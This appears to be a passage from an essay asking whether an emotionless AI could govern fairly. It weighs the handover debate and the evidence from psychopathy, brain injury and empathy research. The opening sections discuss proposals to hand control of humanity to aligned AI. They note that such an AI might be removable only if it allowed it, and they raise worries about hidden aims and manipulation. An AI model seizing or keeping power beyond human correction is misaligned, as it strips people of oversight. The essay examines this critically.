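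Now suppose the council dissolves itself, and the agency sets the policy and hears appeals against its own rulings. Weber would object that the official had become the leader. A follower of Kolodny would object if the agency counted as someone, or if its developer could secretly direct it. Empathy would not meet either objection, because it would not make the agency any easier for tenants to vote out. But an agency that cared might now pass Michael Slote's test of empathic concern, because it would be the lawmaker.

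### Alexander and Teslo on handover

The recent dispute over handover concerns a machine in this position with power over everything. Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that *aligned* AIs, whose goals fit what people want from them, may serve those interests best if put in control. Alexander finds the second view plausible. This view treats the state as a service provider, like a water company, and judges it by what it delivers.

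Alexander's five versions of handover are called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". A night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so that name suggests a much smaller transfer of power than "God" does. The writer Ruxandra Teslo believes he favours "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

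Alexander sees little left for people to decide if an AI would act on everyone's reasons better than they could. This resembles Raz's normal justification thesis without the independence condition. Teslo thinks something important would be missing even if the AI did its job well, because humans would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that reducing human agency has never before been a technology's stated goal.

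In theory, a referendum could supply the consent. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, so a referendum would probably fail today. A yes vote would also bind people not yet born. Constitutions do that too, but later generations can amend them. Under Alexander's last proposal, later generations could change course only if the AI let them.

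In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a fuller defence of handover, arguing that representative democracy is already a partial handover, because voters pass decisions to politicians, and that wise AIs could do better still. On several plausible moral views, a system of government should be judged by the quality of its decisions, not by whether people take part in making them. As a compromise, humans could keep the resources near Earth and stay involved in the decisions they care about most, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space.

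The comparison with democracy leaves out voters' collective power to dismiss a government. A single voter has almost no chance of changing a national result, and a benevolent AI might give her more freedom in daily life than she has now, but after a full handover no majority, however large, could dismiss the AI. Weber described a version of this bargain in 1918, when he warned that people who came to value nothing in government except efficient administration and the welfare it provided might end up as powerless as the peasants of ancient Egypt.

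The compromise is more promising because it leaves some decisions with humans even if an AI would make them better. The disagreement is then about which decisions should stay with humans. Teslo wants humanity to keep control of its overall direction, and reserving decisions near Earth for humans would secure that only if the AIs elsewhere could not take those decisions back.

None of this depends on whether the AI feels. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou, another critic, objects to a future under "loving, paternalistic intelligences" as well as to harsher ones. Despain Zhou argues that people's wills conflict and that no single authority can be trusted with all of them. Under a permanent peace, some people would lose power permanently, and they would be right to reject that loss, which an AI's love for them would not reverse.

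Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. Feeling might seem relevant here, as a reason to expect an AI to treat people well once nobody could force it to. Bentham's Bulldog lists compassion among the virtues that AIs could have to a greater degree than people, but none of the blogger's conditions for a handover requires an AI to feel. They include strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, a willingness to revise its values, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. An AI might meet them all even if its compassion consisted only of reliably aiming at people's good.

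Feeling matters more directly in another of Bentham's Bulldog's proposals, to give digital minds political rights because their welfare matters morally. The blogger expects that such minds could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Under this proposal, a capacity to suffer or flourish would entitle an AI to vote but not to rule. Kolodny's objection to superiors has less force against a majority of equal citizens, even if most of them are digital. But software, unlike people, can be copied at will before an election, so whoever controlled the copying could decide the result.

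## Can anyone tell right from wrong without emotion?

The judgement version of the empathy objection rests on the premise that nobody can reliably tell right from wrong without emotion. Philosophers argued about this long before computers existed. *Sentimentalists* think moral judgement depends on feeling, while *rationalists* think reason alone can be enough. They also disagree about what moves people to act on their judgements, and that question matters more to the restraint version.

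### Hume, Smith and Kant

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". He argued that someone who examines a murder will find motives, thoughts and movements, but won't find its wickedness until he notices his own disapproval. Hume also argued from motivation.

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone never moves anyone. It tells people how to get what they want, but not what to want.
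3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume and his friend Adam Smith both knew that raw feeling often leads to bad judgments. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith says we should look at our conduct as an *impartial spectator* would, an imagined bystander who knows the facts and has no stake in them. A man furious with his neighbour should ask whether such a bystander could share his fury. On this account, reflection works by correcting feelings, so a being without feelings would give it nothing to correct.

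Immanuel Kant, the leading rationalist, thought that reason could supply the moral law by itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. An official tempted to sell safety certificates, for instance, can work out that if every official did so, a certificate would prove nothing and nobody would pay for one. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering but helps them out of duty. Kant thought this man's help had a moral worth that a naturally sympathetic person's help lacks.

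Even the cold man, who looks like a model for an unfeeling official, feels something. Kant says that the man acts from respect for the moral law, a feeling that reason itself produces. In a later book, Kant wrote that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. So his account supports the claim that a ruler can do without sympathy, but it is doubtful support for the claim that a ruler can do without feeling altogether.

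### The comparison with psychopaths

Critics of AI often support the sentimentalist side by comparing AI to psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include superficial charm, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The critics point out that psychopaths can be clever, but that this does not make them good.

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh used the comparison with psychopaths to argue against robots that only follow rules. If morality depends on emotions, and robots have none, then such robots would be psychopathic and therefore dangerous. But he suggested that engineers might one day build robots that learn to *appear* to have emotions. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances to judge one another's emotions.

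Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being that cannot feel cannot be a moral agent, however it behaves. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences, and Véliz thinks algorithms are a partial version of one. She argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, in her view, the woman's aching arms trigger an instruction but do not give the robot a reason to help. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not bring moral understanding. Psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and allows that moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary too.

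Two other versions of the comparison are about manipulation. Catrin Misselhorn (2024), in The Conversation, argues that AI cannot have real empathy because it doesn't know what it is like to feel anything. Like a psychopath, it can still recognise emotions and imitate concern, and use both to steer people. She adds that an AI system, unlike a psychopath, gets its purposes from its designers, who may want it to calm a driver, sell a product or win votes for a candidate. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, fear the same of machines with cognitive but not emotional empathy, but they limit their argument to healthcare. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems to respond to their feelings as they talk. Unlike Véliz, they say their argument doesn't depend on whether AI has conscious experiences. They think AI lacks the motives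 and agency to direct its attention towards helping a particular patient, so any help it gives is accidental.

Coeckelbergh thinks a robot would be dangerous if it had only rules to follow, while Misselhorn worries about a machine that reads people well enough to manipulate them. Large language models are closer to Misselhorn's description. But manipulation is a fault of conduct, and someone could object to it without thinking that morality depends on feeling. Misselhorn grants that empathy "might not be strictly necessary for morality". Coeckelbergh's and Véliz's arguments do depend on a link between feeling and moral understanding, and comparing machines to psychopaths supports them only if psychopaths fail to understand morality.

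### What psychopaths know

The best-known evidence that psychopaths fail to tell right from wrong comes from a task first used with children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They seem to treat the ban on hitting as *moral* and the ban on talking as merely *conventional*. In a study published in 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair proposed that people who feel no distress at others' suffering come to see all rules as the same kind.

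*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) discusses an odd feature of this result. If psychopaths see all rules as mere conventions, they should have said that hitting is fine with permission. Instead they said that nothing on the list was fine, even with permission. Blair suspected that these men, who hoped for release, wanted to show how seriously they now took every rule. Others have replied that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths see every rule as moral.

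In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half. This kept prisoners from calling everything wrong in order to look reformed. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did as well as the others, and the researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

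Levy thinks they concluded too much. In his view, the reworded question was about what most people would call wrong, whereas Blair had asked for prisoners' own opinions. An anthropologist can sort a culture's taboos correctly without believing in any of them. Levy also notes that prisoners with the most marked emotional deficits did somewhat worse. He thinks psychopaths know *about* morality but don't believe some central parts of it.

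The difference would matter in a ruler. An official with only an anthropologist's knowledge could apply her society's moral rules faithfully, which might be enough for most benefits claims. But in a society that accepted slavery, she would also apply the rules that allowed it, and her knowledge would give her no reason to object.

Other researchers have tested psychopaths with moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five, and with questionnaires that measure how people justify their choices. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies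 and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Even the small figure is hard to read as evidence of a defect. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer to the dilemmas, but utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, think it is often the correct one. The figure could also understate a defect, because most of the participants were students or members of the public who filled in a personality questionnaire, and only about a tenth came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals. Adult offenders may also have learned what to say. Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, found broader abnormalities in the moral reasoning of young offenders, and suggested that adults either reason more maturely or present their reasoning better.

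The simplest explanation that Marshall and colleagues offer is that psychopaths understand morality but don't care to act on it. Tassy and colleagues (2013) found something similar in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, which asked 102 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about the same dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were readier to say that they *would* sacrifice someone, but no readier to call it acceptable. The pattern may not hold for offenders, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports no meaningful link between their total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions. Indifference also doesn't seem to be the full explanation. In an online American study that *Beyond Trolleyology* describes, participants judged either what they found acceptable themselves or what society would, and the results suggested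 that psychopathy goes with differences in both judgments.

If psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, that counts against Hume's first premise, because their moral judgements don't move them. Véliz and Levy could defend the premise by denying that these are real moral judgements. Either way, the evidence supports the restraint version of the empathy objection more than the judgement version. Psychopaths often behave very badly while giving nearly normal answers to moral questions, so a machine's good answers would not show that it could be trusted with power unsupervised.

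### Injuries to the prefrontal cortex

Psychopaths have usually been different since childhood, so it is hard to separate their lack of emotion from everything else about them. People who lose part of their emotional life through an injury allow a cleaner comparison. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described several patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, above the eyes, that people need for normal emotional responses. The most famous, whom he called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), had been a successful businessman until surgeons removed a tumour. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning, and could think of plenty of ways to handle a social problem. But he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. After listing his options in one test, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

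Elliot kept his knowledge but lost the ability to make sensible choices. His disasters mostly hurt himself, though, so they are weak evidence of how he would have treated people in his power.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested moral decisions about others. They recruited six patients with prefrontal damage acquired in adulthood, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. A clinician had rated the six patients' empathy, guilt and embarrassment as moderately to severely impaired in nearly every case. All the participants read 50 scenarios and said whether they would take the action proposed in each.

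The patients answered most of the scenarios like everyone else. When the only reason to hurt someone was selfish, as in abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, every patient refused. They differed on 13 scenarios in which a horrifying act would save a greater number of lives, such as smothering one's baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would agree to the act in these scenarios were about five times those for the other participants.

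Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in this narrow class of cases. Damasio, who took part in the study, said in Science News' *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge dilemmas "on the basis of reason alone, of emotion alone, or of a mixture". But normal judgement is not always correct, and philosophers still disagree about whether to smother the baby. The researchers also asked "Would you…?", the question on which psychopathic traits made a difference in Tassy's study. The patients may have known as well as anyone that smothering a baby is terrible, but felt less of what stops other people from doing it.

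The finding suggests that government officials who lacked these emotions might refuse every plainly cruel order but agree more readily to sacrifice a few people for the many. Whether that is a failing depends on the case. A health minister has to accept that some patients will die because the money went to others, but a minister who orders the killing of innocent hostages to shorten a war is probably wrong.

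Brain injuries in infancy have worse effects than those in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up to lie and steal without remorse, and, unlike patients injured as adults, both reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level typical of young children. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that people may need emotion to learn right from wrong, even if they can remember the difference without it.

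### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autism counts against the sentimentalists. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, yet many are conscientious, and some hold to fairness and honesty more strictly than the people around them. If a lack of empathy made psychopaths immoral, one might expect autistic people to be immoral too. Kennett offers a Kantian explanation. She thinks psychopaths lack *concern for reasons*, a settled wish to find out what one has reason to do and to do it. Someone with that concern can recognise that other people's interests count as her own do, and can work out with effort what others sense intuitively. Concern for reasons would help her find the right act and also move her to do it.

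Kennett's argument is weaker than it looks because she relies on a broad notion of empathy. Psychologists have since tended to describe autism as mainly a difficulty with cognitive empathy, and psychopathy as mainly a lack of emotional empathy and compassion. An autistic man may miss the signs that his sister is upset but be very sorry once she tells him. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules, which would make sense if other people's distress still affected them. Many autistic people also reject the idea that they lack empathy, and say others misread them just as often. So a sentimentalist can reply that compassion supports autistic people's morality as it does everyone else's.

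Autism seems to show that people can be good without being quick to read others. This only slightly helps the case for machines, which may be the opposite: skilled at reading people but not distressed by what they find. Kennett's positive idea holds up better than her example. Like Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, it doesn't include sympathy. But a concern is still a way of caring about something, and the autistic people in Kennett's examples care a great deal.

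### From human minds to machines

Nobody in any of these studies lacked emotion altogether. Koenigs and colleagues' patients had normal everyday moods, and in an earlier experiment patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently out of anger. Psychopaths get bored and lose their tempers. Patients injured as adults had learned right from wrong before the damage. These people's ability to answer moral questions therefore does not show that something without feelings could answer them, or could have learned to.

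It is just as risky to infer that a machine without feeling would behave like a psychopath. An injured or disordered brain has lost something that the rest of the brain relies on, but a machine built without emotion may do the same work by other means, much as a motorcycle is designed to run on two wheels and a car is not. Psychopaths' crimes also stem partly from impulsiveness and from appetites for money, sex and status, which a machine need not have. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes fears that some kinds of AI would be sociopathic by default, but his reason is how they would learn. Whether he is right depends on the machine's design, so studies of prisoners can't settle it.

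Large language models learn from text written by people who have emotions. Even if humans needed emotion to discover that cruelty is wrong, a model might still learn this from the text, much as Elliot kept what he had learned before his operation. This also makes a model's high scores on moral tests less impressive. Stories about runaway trains and children who hit their classmates are common in its training text, so it could answer as Levy's anthropologist would. Cases unlike anything in that text would test its judgement better. To test restraint, researchers would have to observe what the system does when a harmful act would help it reach a goal and it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

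### Right reasons or right behaviour

Even a machine that passed both of those tests could face another objection, which Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised against autonomous weapons in 2015. They granted for the sake of argument that such weapons might choose targets as well as a good soldier or better. But they argued that the weapons could not choose for the right reasons, or for any reasons, because a machine has no beliefs or desires and cannot regard anything as counting in favour of an act.

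Purves and his colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers in a just war. One is a racist who enlists because he longs to kill members of the invaders' ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but it still seems bad to send him. The other is a sociopath, who takes no pleasure in killing but doesn't see harm to people as a reason against it. They conclude that, given the choice, an army should send someone who feels the seriousness of what he is doing. They accept that other considerations can outweigh this, for example if the machines would save enough lives.

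Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders defended the opposite view in 2004. They proposed that something is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm, interact with its surroundings, change without outside prompting and adapt its own rules. They called this "mind-less morality". As Véliz explains, they separate *accountability*, which requires only being the source of an act, from *responsibility*, which requires the right intentions. On this view, an AI that wrongly stopped a thousand people's benefits would be accountable, and people could repair, isolate or delete it without asking what it had intended.

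Véliz replies that morality involves praise and blame, and that nobody earns praise for doing right by accident. She also fears that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the humans who designed and deployed them will escape blame. That danger is real, but a law could prevent it without settling what machines feel. Albania's decree, for example, made Edi Rama responsible for Diella.

Reasons do matter to conduct, because an agent that does right for the wrong reason may stop when circumstances change, like a king who spares his people only for praise. Véliz gives the example of an algorithm programmed not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. It would refuse to vaccinate children because it responds to tears instead of suffering. Véliz thinks that adding exceptions would only produce more stand-ins. She may be right about hand-written rules, but it is less clear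 that a system that learns from millions of examples must make the same mistake, or that feeling is the only way to avoid it, since people who feel a great deal also get upset by tears and put off the injection.

Once a machine responds to the right things, the remaining objection is that none of them matters to it. The racist soldier is a poor comparison because a machine that feels nothing cannot hate anyone. The sociopath is a closer one, but most patients would choose a sociopathic surgeon who lost one patient in a hundred over a kind one who lost five, as long as the sociopath could do nothing but operate.

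## Does human empathy treat people fairly?

The usual reply to the empathy objection is that human feeling is partial, meaning that it gives more weight to the interests of people who are near, similar, appealing or on one's own side. Most people accept partiality from parents, but an official who allocates hospital beds that way wrongs the patients who lose out. If empathy makes people partial, a machine without it might allocate things more fairly. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have made the best-known case against empathy, but some of the evidence for that case has not held up.

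### What Bloom and Prinz object to

Bloom attacks only emotional empathy, first in *Against Empathy* (2014), a Boston Review essay, and then in a book of the same title. In the book, he calls cognitive empathy morally neutral, since con men and torturers need it as much as good people do. He recommends "rational compassion", which means reasoning about how to help people while feeling "a more distanced love and kindness and concern" for them (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine).

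Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which falls on a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark. People find it easier to feel for someone who looks like them, and they cannot feel a thousand times more for a thousand victims than for one. *Against Empathy*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book, gives two examples. People feel for a baby who has fallen down a well more easily than for the billions whom climate change will harm. And after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, strangers sent the survivors millions of dollars' worth of gifts, though Bloom points out that Chicago alone lost more schoolchildren to murder that year. He also blames empathy for war and atrocity, but that claim needs separate historical evidence.

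Stephen Pope, a theologian who reviewed Bloom's book, objects that most people use "empathy" to mean caring. He doubts that anyone thinks feeling what others feel is strictly necessary for being good. Many critics of AI rule also seem to mean caring, and Bloom's argument doesn't apply to them, because he favours caring too.

In *Against Empathy* (2011), published before Bloom's essay, Prinz also attacks emotional empathy. He is a sentimentalist like Hume, but he denies that the feelings behind moral judgements are empathetic. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, while an onlooker who condemns the robber feels angry. People can also condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim. Prinz would rather people relied on anger at injustice, guilt, and pleasure in helping. He also prefers "concern", which is close to compassion, to empathy. Empathy with a drug addict who has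 just taken a dose might make an onlooker share her euphoria, but concern would make him worry about her.

Bloom wants to replace empathy with reason and compassion, and Prinz with other emotions. Neither recommends a decision-maker that feels nothing, and Prinz says he does "not advocate a heartless morality". Defenders of AI government can use these arguments to show that emotional empathy is a poor guide, but they need a separate argument to show that an official can do without feeling altogether.

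### The sick child in the queue

The experiment that best fits a public official's job comes from *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for a drug that would make her remaining time more comfortable. The researchers told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. They then offered everyone the chance to move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. About a third of the objective listeners moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

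Sheri was fictional, but the participants didn't know that. In a companion experiment, people who favoured the person they felt for agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair. Empathy had given them a reason to set fairness aside without changing their idea of what was fair, so better moral knowledge would not solve the problem.

Bloom and Prinz both cite the queue experiment against empathy, but it is poor evidence against empathy as they define it. Batson uses "empathy" to mean compassion, as his essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) makes clear. Prinz says in a companion paper, *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011), that Batson's version might be better called "concern". If so, the experiment counts against concern, which Prinz prefers to empathy, and against the compassion that Bloom prefers. Participants told to imagine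 Sheri's feelings may have both shared those feelings and felt concern for her, and the result doesn't show which response led them to move her up the list.

A hospital could prevent this without hiring less empathetic staff. It could bar anyone who has met a patient from reordering the list, or require a second official to approve each change. The finding is therefore a good reason to limit discretion over queues, but less of a reason to want officials who feel nothing.

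### One victim or many

Bloom's claim that empathy favours the one over the many draws on research into the *identifiable victim effect*, a tendency to give more to a particular person than to people known only through statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the classic experiments in *Sympathy and callousness*. In one, they paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had only figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. On average, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

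Half the participants had first read a short explanation of the effect. They gave similar amounts to the two appeals, but only because they gave less to Rokia. The average donation to her fell to $1.36, while the statistical appeal raised $1.26. In another experiment, adding the figures to Rokia's story cut average donations from $2.38 to $1.43. This seems to be a problem for rational compassion, since thinking harder made people less generous to one child and no more generous to the others.

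Later work gives good reason to doubt the effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would explain 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results to allow for journals' preference for positive findings, and the correlation fell almost to zero. They also repeated two of Small and colleagues' experiments with about a thousand people online and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Maier's participants only said what they would give, whereas Small's gave real money, so the original result could still hold for real gifts. But it is no longer well established, and neither is the finding that deliberation makes people less generous.

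Other researchers have found much the same. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a child's picture or story strengthened people's emotions without making them willing to give more. In one of them, people were willing to give less after reading a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer than after reading a description of the hospital's work.

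In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) asked people to judge imaginary medical projects, in ten studies with 9,187 participants. He found no preference for saving a few identified patients over a larger number of anonymous ones. He did find that people favored projects that helped a larger share of those in need, even when no patient was identified. People who read about a single project rated it 73 out of 100 on average if it would treat all four of the patients who needed help, but 44 if it would treat six out of a hundred. When other participants saw the two projects side by side and had to choose, they split about evenly. People can give too little weight to how many patients a project helps even when it is described only in figures, so removing empathy would not be enough to correct this.

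Feeling probably still matters to donors. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) combined earlier research on charitable giving and found that people who say they care about effectiveness give more (a correlation of 0.42). But when researchers tried to change how effective a charity seemed, giving hardly changed (a correlation of 0.03). They conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money, but "give like empathic ones".

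Only one part of Bloom's complaint still holds, the claim that people respond weakly to numbers. Maier and colleagues suggest that donors ignore the number of victims more than they favor one victim over many. Ignoring the number would still be a serious fault in someone who runs a health service.

### A health budget with invented numbers

Suppose a regional health service has £1 million left this year and can pay for one of two things. The figures here are invented. Anna, who is six, has a rare cancer, and her parents have been on television every night this week. An experimental treatment would use the whole £1 million and raise her chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent. The same money would screen 20,000 newborn babies, at £50 each, for a disorder that affects one in 2,000. Early treatment would reduce deaths among the ten affected babies from four to one.

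| Invented figures | Anna's treatment | Newborn screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1 million | £1 million |
| People who receive it | 1 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths without it | 0.9 | 4 |
| Expected deaths with it | 0.4 | 1 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.5 | 3 |

An official who meets Anna's parents and pays for her treatment saves half a life on average but gives up the three lives that screening would have saved. No one will campaign for those three babies, because without screening nobody knows who they are until they fall ill.

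Some philosophers would defend the official without appealing to empathy. Anna's chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points, while screening raises each baby's by only 0.015, so Anna has by far the strongest individual claim. But three particular babies will probably die, and if we knew their names, each would have a claim at least as strong as Anna's.

The calculation also assumes a fixed budget. If Anna's story persuades viewers to donate £1 million that they would otherwise have spent on holidays, she gets her treatment and the babies still get their screening. Small and colleagues similarly suggest that money raised for one famous victim may be a "second best". It could have saved more lives elsewhere, but people might not otherwise have given it. Gifts can compete with one another, though. Loewenstein and Small (2007) suspect that donations after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami left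 less for survivors of the Pakistan earthquake the following year. Empathy is a worse guide for an official dividing a fixed sum than for a charity trying to raise new money.

### Insiders and outsiders

A public official also decides between groups, where partiality may be harder to excuse. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group. In *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015), participants reported more empathy for members of their own group than for members of a competing one, even though the researchers had just created the groups and assigned people to them.

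In 2017 the same three researchers asked what this gap predicts. They surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees, and Greeks about Germans, and measured general empathic concern separately from empathy for each group. People who felt more for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to let them come to harm. People who felt more for their own group tended to have the opposite attitudes. Both patterns held among people with the same general level of empathic concern.

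Surveys like these can't show that the gap causes the attitudes, since dislike of a group could produce both. But they suggest that a warm-hearted official isn't necessarily fair. Training that made border officials more empathetic in general might increase their empathy for compatriots as well as refugees, and leave refugees no better off.

Erlandsson tested such partiality by asking participants, recruited through an American website, to choose between medical projects that would save lives. When an American project and a Polish one would each save six patients, 85 per cent chose the American one. That share fell to 47 per cent when the American project would save four patients and the Polish one six, so nationality seems to have worked mainly as a tie-breaker. But 70 per cent chose to save one relative over three strangers. These choices may have come from a sense of duty instead of empathy,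 and rules can be partial in the same way. A law that puts citizens ahead of foreigners does so whether an empathetic official, an unfeeling one or a machine applies it.

### Choosing whom to feel for

The psychologists Jamil Zaki and Daryl Cameron think that critics such as Bloom mistake a habit for a fixed limit. In their view, people choose, often without noticing, whether to empathise. They avoid it when it would be painful or expensive and seek it when it would be rewarding. So if people don't feel for crowds or foreigners, it may be because they don't want to, and what they want can change.

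Cameron and Keith Payne tested this in 2011 by studying why compassion seems to fall as the number of victims grows. Participants felt less for eight children than for one only if they expected to be asked for money. The drop also appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. That is easier to explain if people are protecting themselves from a demand they expect to be overwhelming than if human minds cannot respond to large numbers.

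In 2019 Cameron and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. If they chose one deck, they had to describe the person in a photograph, and if they chose the other, they had to feel what that person felt. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck only about a third of the time, and they said empathising was harder work. But the reluctance disappeared when the researchers led people to believe they were good at it. Even some psychopaths seem able to choose to empathise. In a 2013 Dutch study, psychopathic offenders watched films of hands hurting or caressing other hands. Their brains responded less than other men's, but much of the difference went away when the researchers asked them to empathise.

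This is good evidence that the limits of empathy can move, but not that they will move towards fairness, because people who choose whom to feel for may choose their friends. An official would have to want to be fair before she made the effort to empathise with a claimant she disliked. Bruneau and colleagues' 2015 experiments suggest that short descriptions of individuals could help. These descriptions reduced the gap in empathy between groups, and worked best when they covered people's thoughts and feelings. But if Bloom is right, vivid stories about individuals also distract people from numbers, so an official who reads them to correct one bias may strengthen another.

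In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) set out how reason might direct empathy. They concede that spontaneous empathy is biased and insensitive to the number of people affected. But they deny that empathy consists of feeling what others feel. Someone who watches a carpenter hit his thumb imagines having a sore thumb but doesn't get one.

1. Empathy is imagining what another person feels.
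2. People can imagine things on purpose as well as automatically.
3. Reason can tell people whose suffering they are wrongly overlooking.
4. So people can deliberately imagine that suffering, and this will make them care more about it.

A smoker can do this for herself by picturing lung cancer in thirty years as vividly as she pictures tomorrow's headache. For a large group, they suggest imagining the suffering of one member picked at random, then reminding oneself that everyone else's is just as real. They admit that this will never raise concern as much as the size of the group warrants. Still, before meeting Anna's parents, the official in the budget example could imagine the parents of one baby who will die without screening.

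Persson and Savulescu's main objection to Bloom is that even if fair policies might be best devised without empathy, they doubt people would act on them without it. Cognitive empathy cannot supply the motive, as Bloom's own example of con men shows. They argue that compassion is no safer a substitute, since it also favours people who are close, friendly or few, probably because it grows out of empathy. They think anger, which Prinz prefers, is no better. Children can learn outrage at people who work on Sundays as easily as outrage at theft. We have to ask who gets hurt to tell which outrage is justified, and Prinz's advice to keep victims out of mind would make that harder.

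Persson and Savulescu disagree with Bloom less than they seem to. Bloom says that if he could design a child's genes, he would be wary of removing empathy and would make sure that reason could override it. Both sides therefore want reason to decide who gets help. They differ over whether people would still care about strangers if they had never imagined a stranger's pain, which is very hard to test because almost everyone has imagined it. Persson and Savulescu's answer is also about human motives, and a machine might have different motives.

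### Noticing strangers at all

Another defence of empathy is that it helps people notice suffering before they decide how to allocate help. An official who divides a budget perfectly among the groups on her list still fails any group that nobody thought to include. The historian Lynn Hunt has argued that eighteenth-century novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, whose heroine is a servant, taught readers to feel for people outside their own class, which helped make the idea of human rights persuasive.

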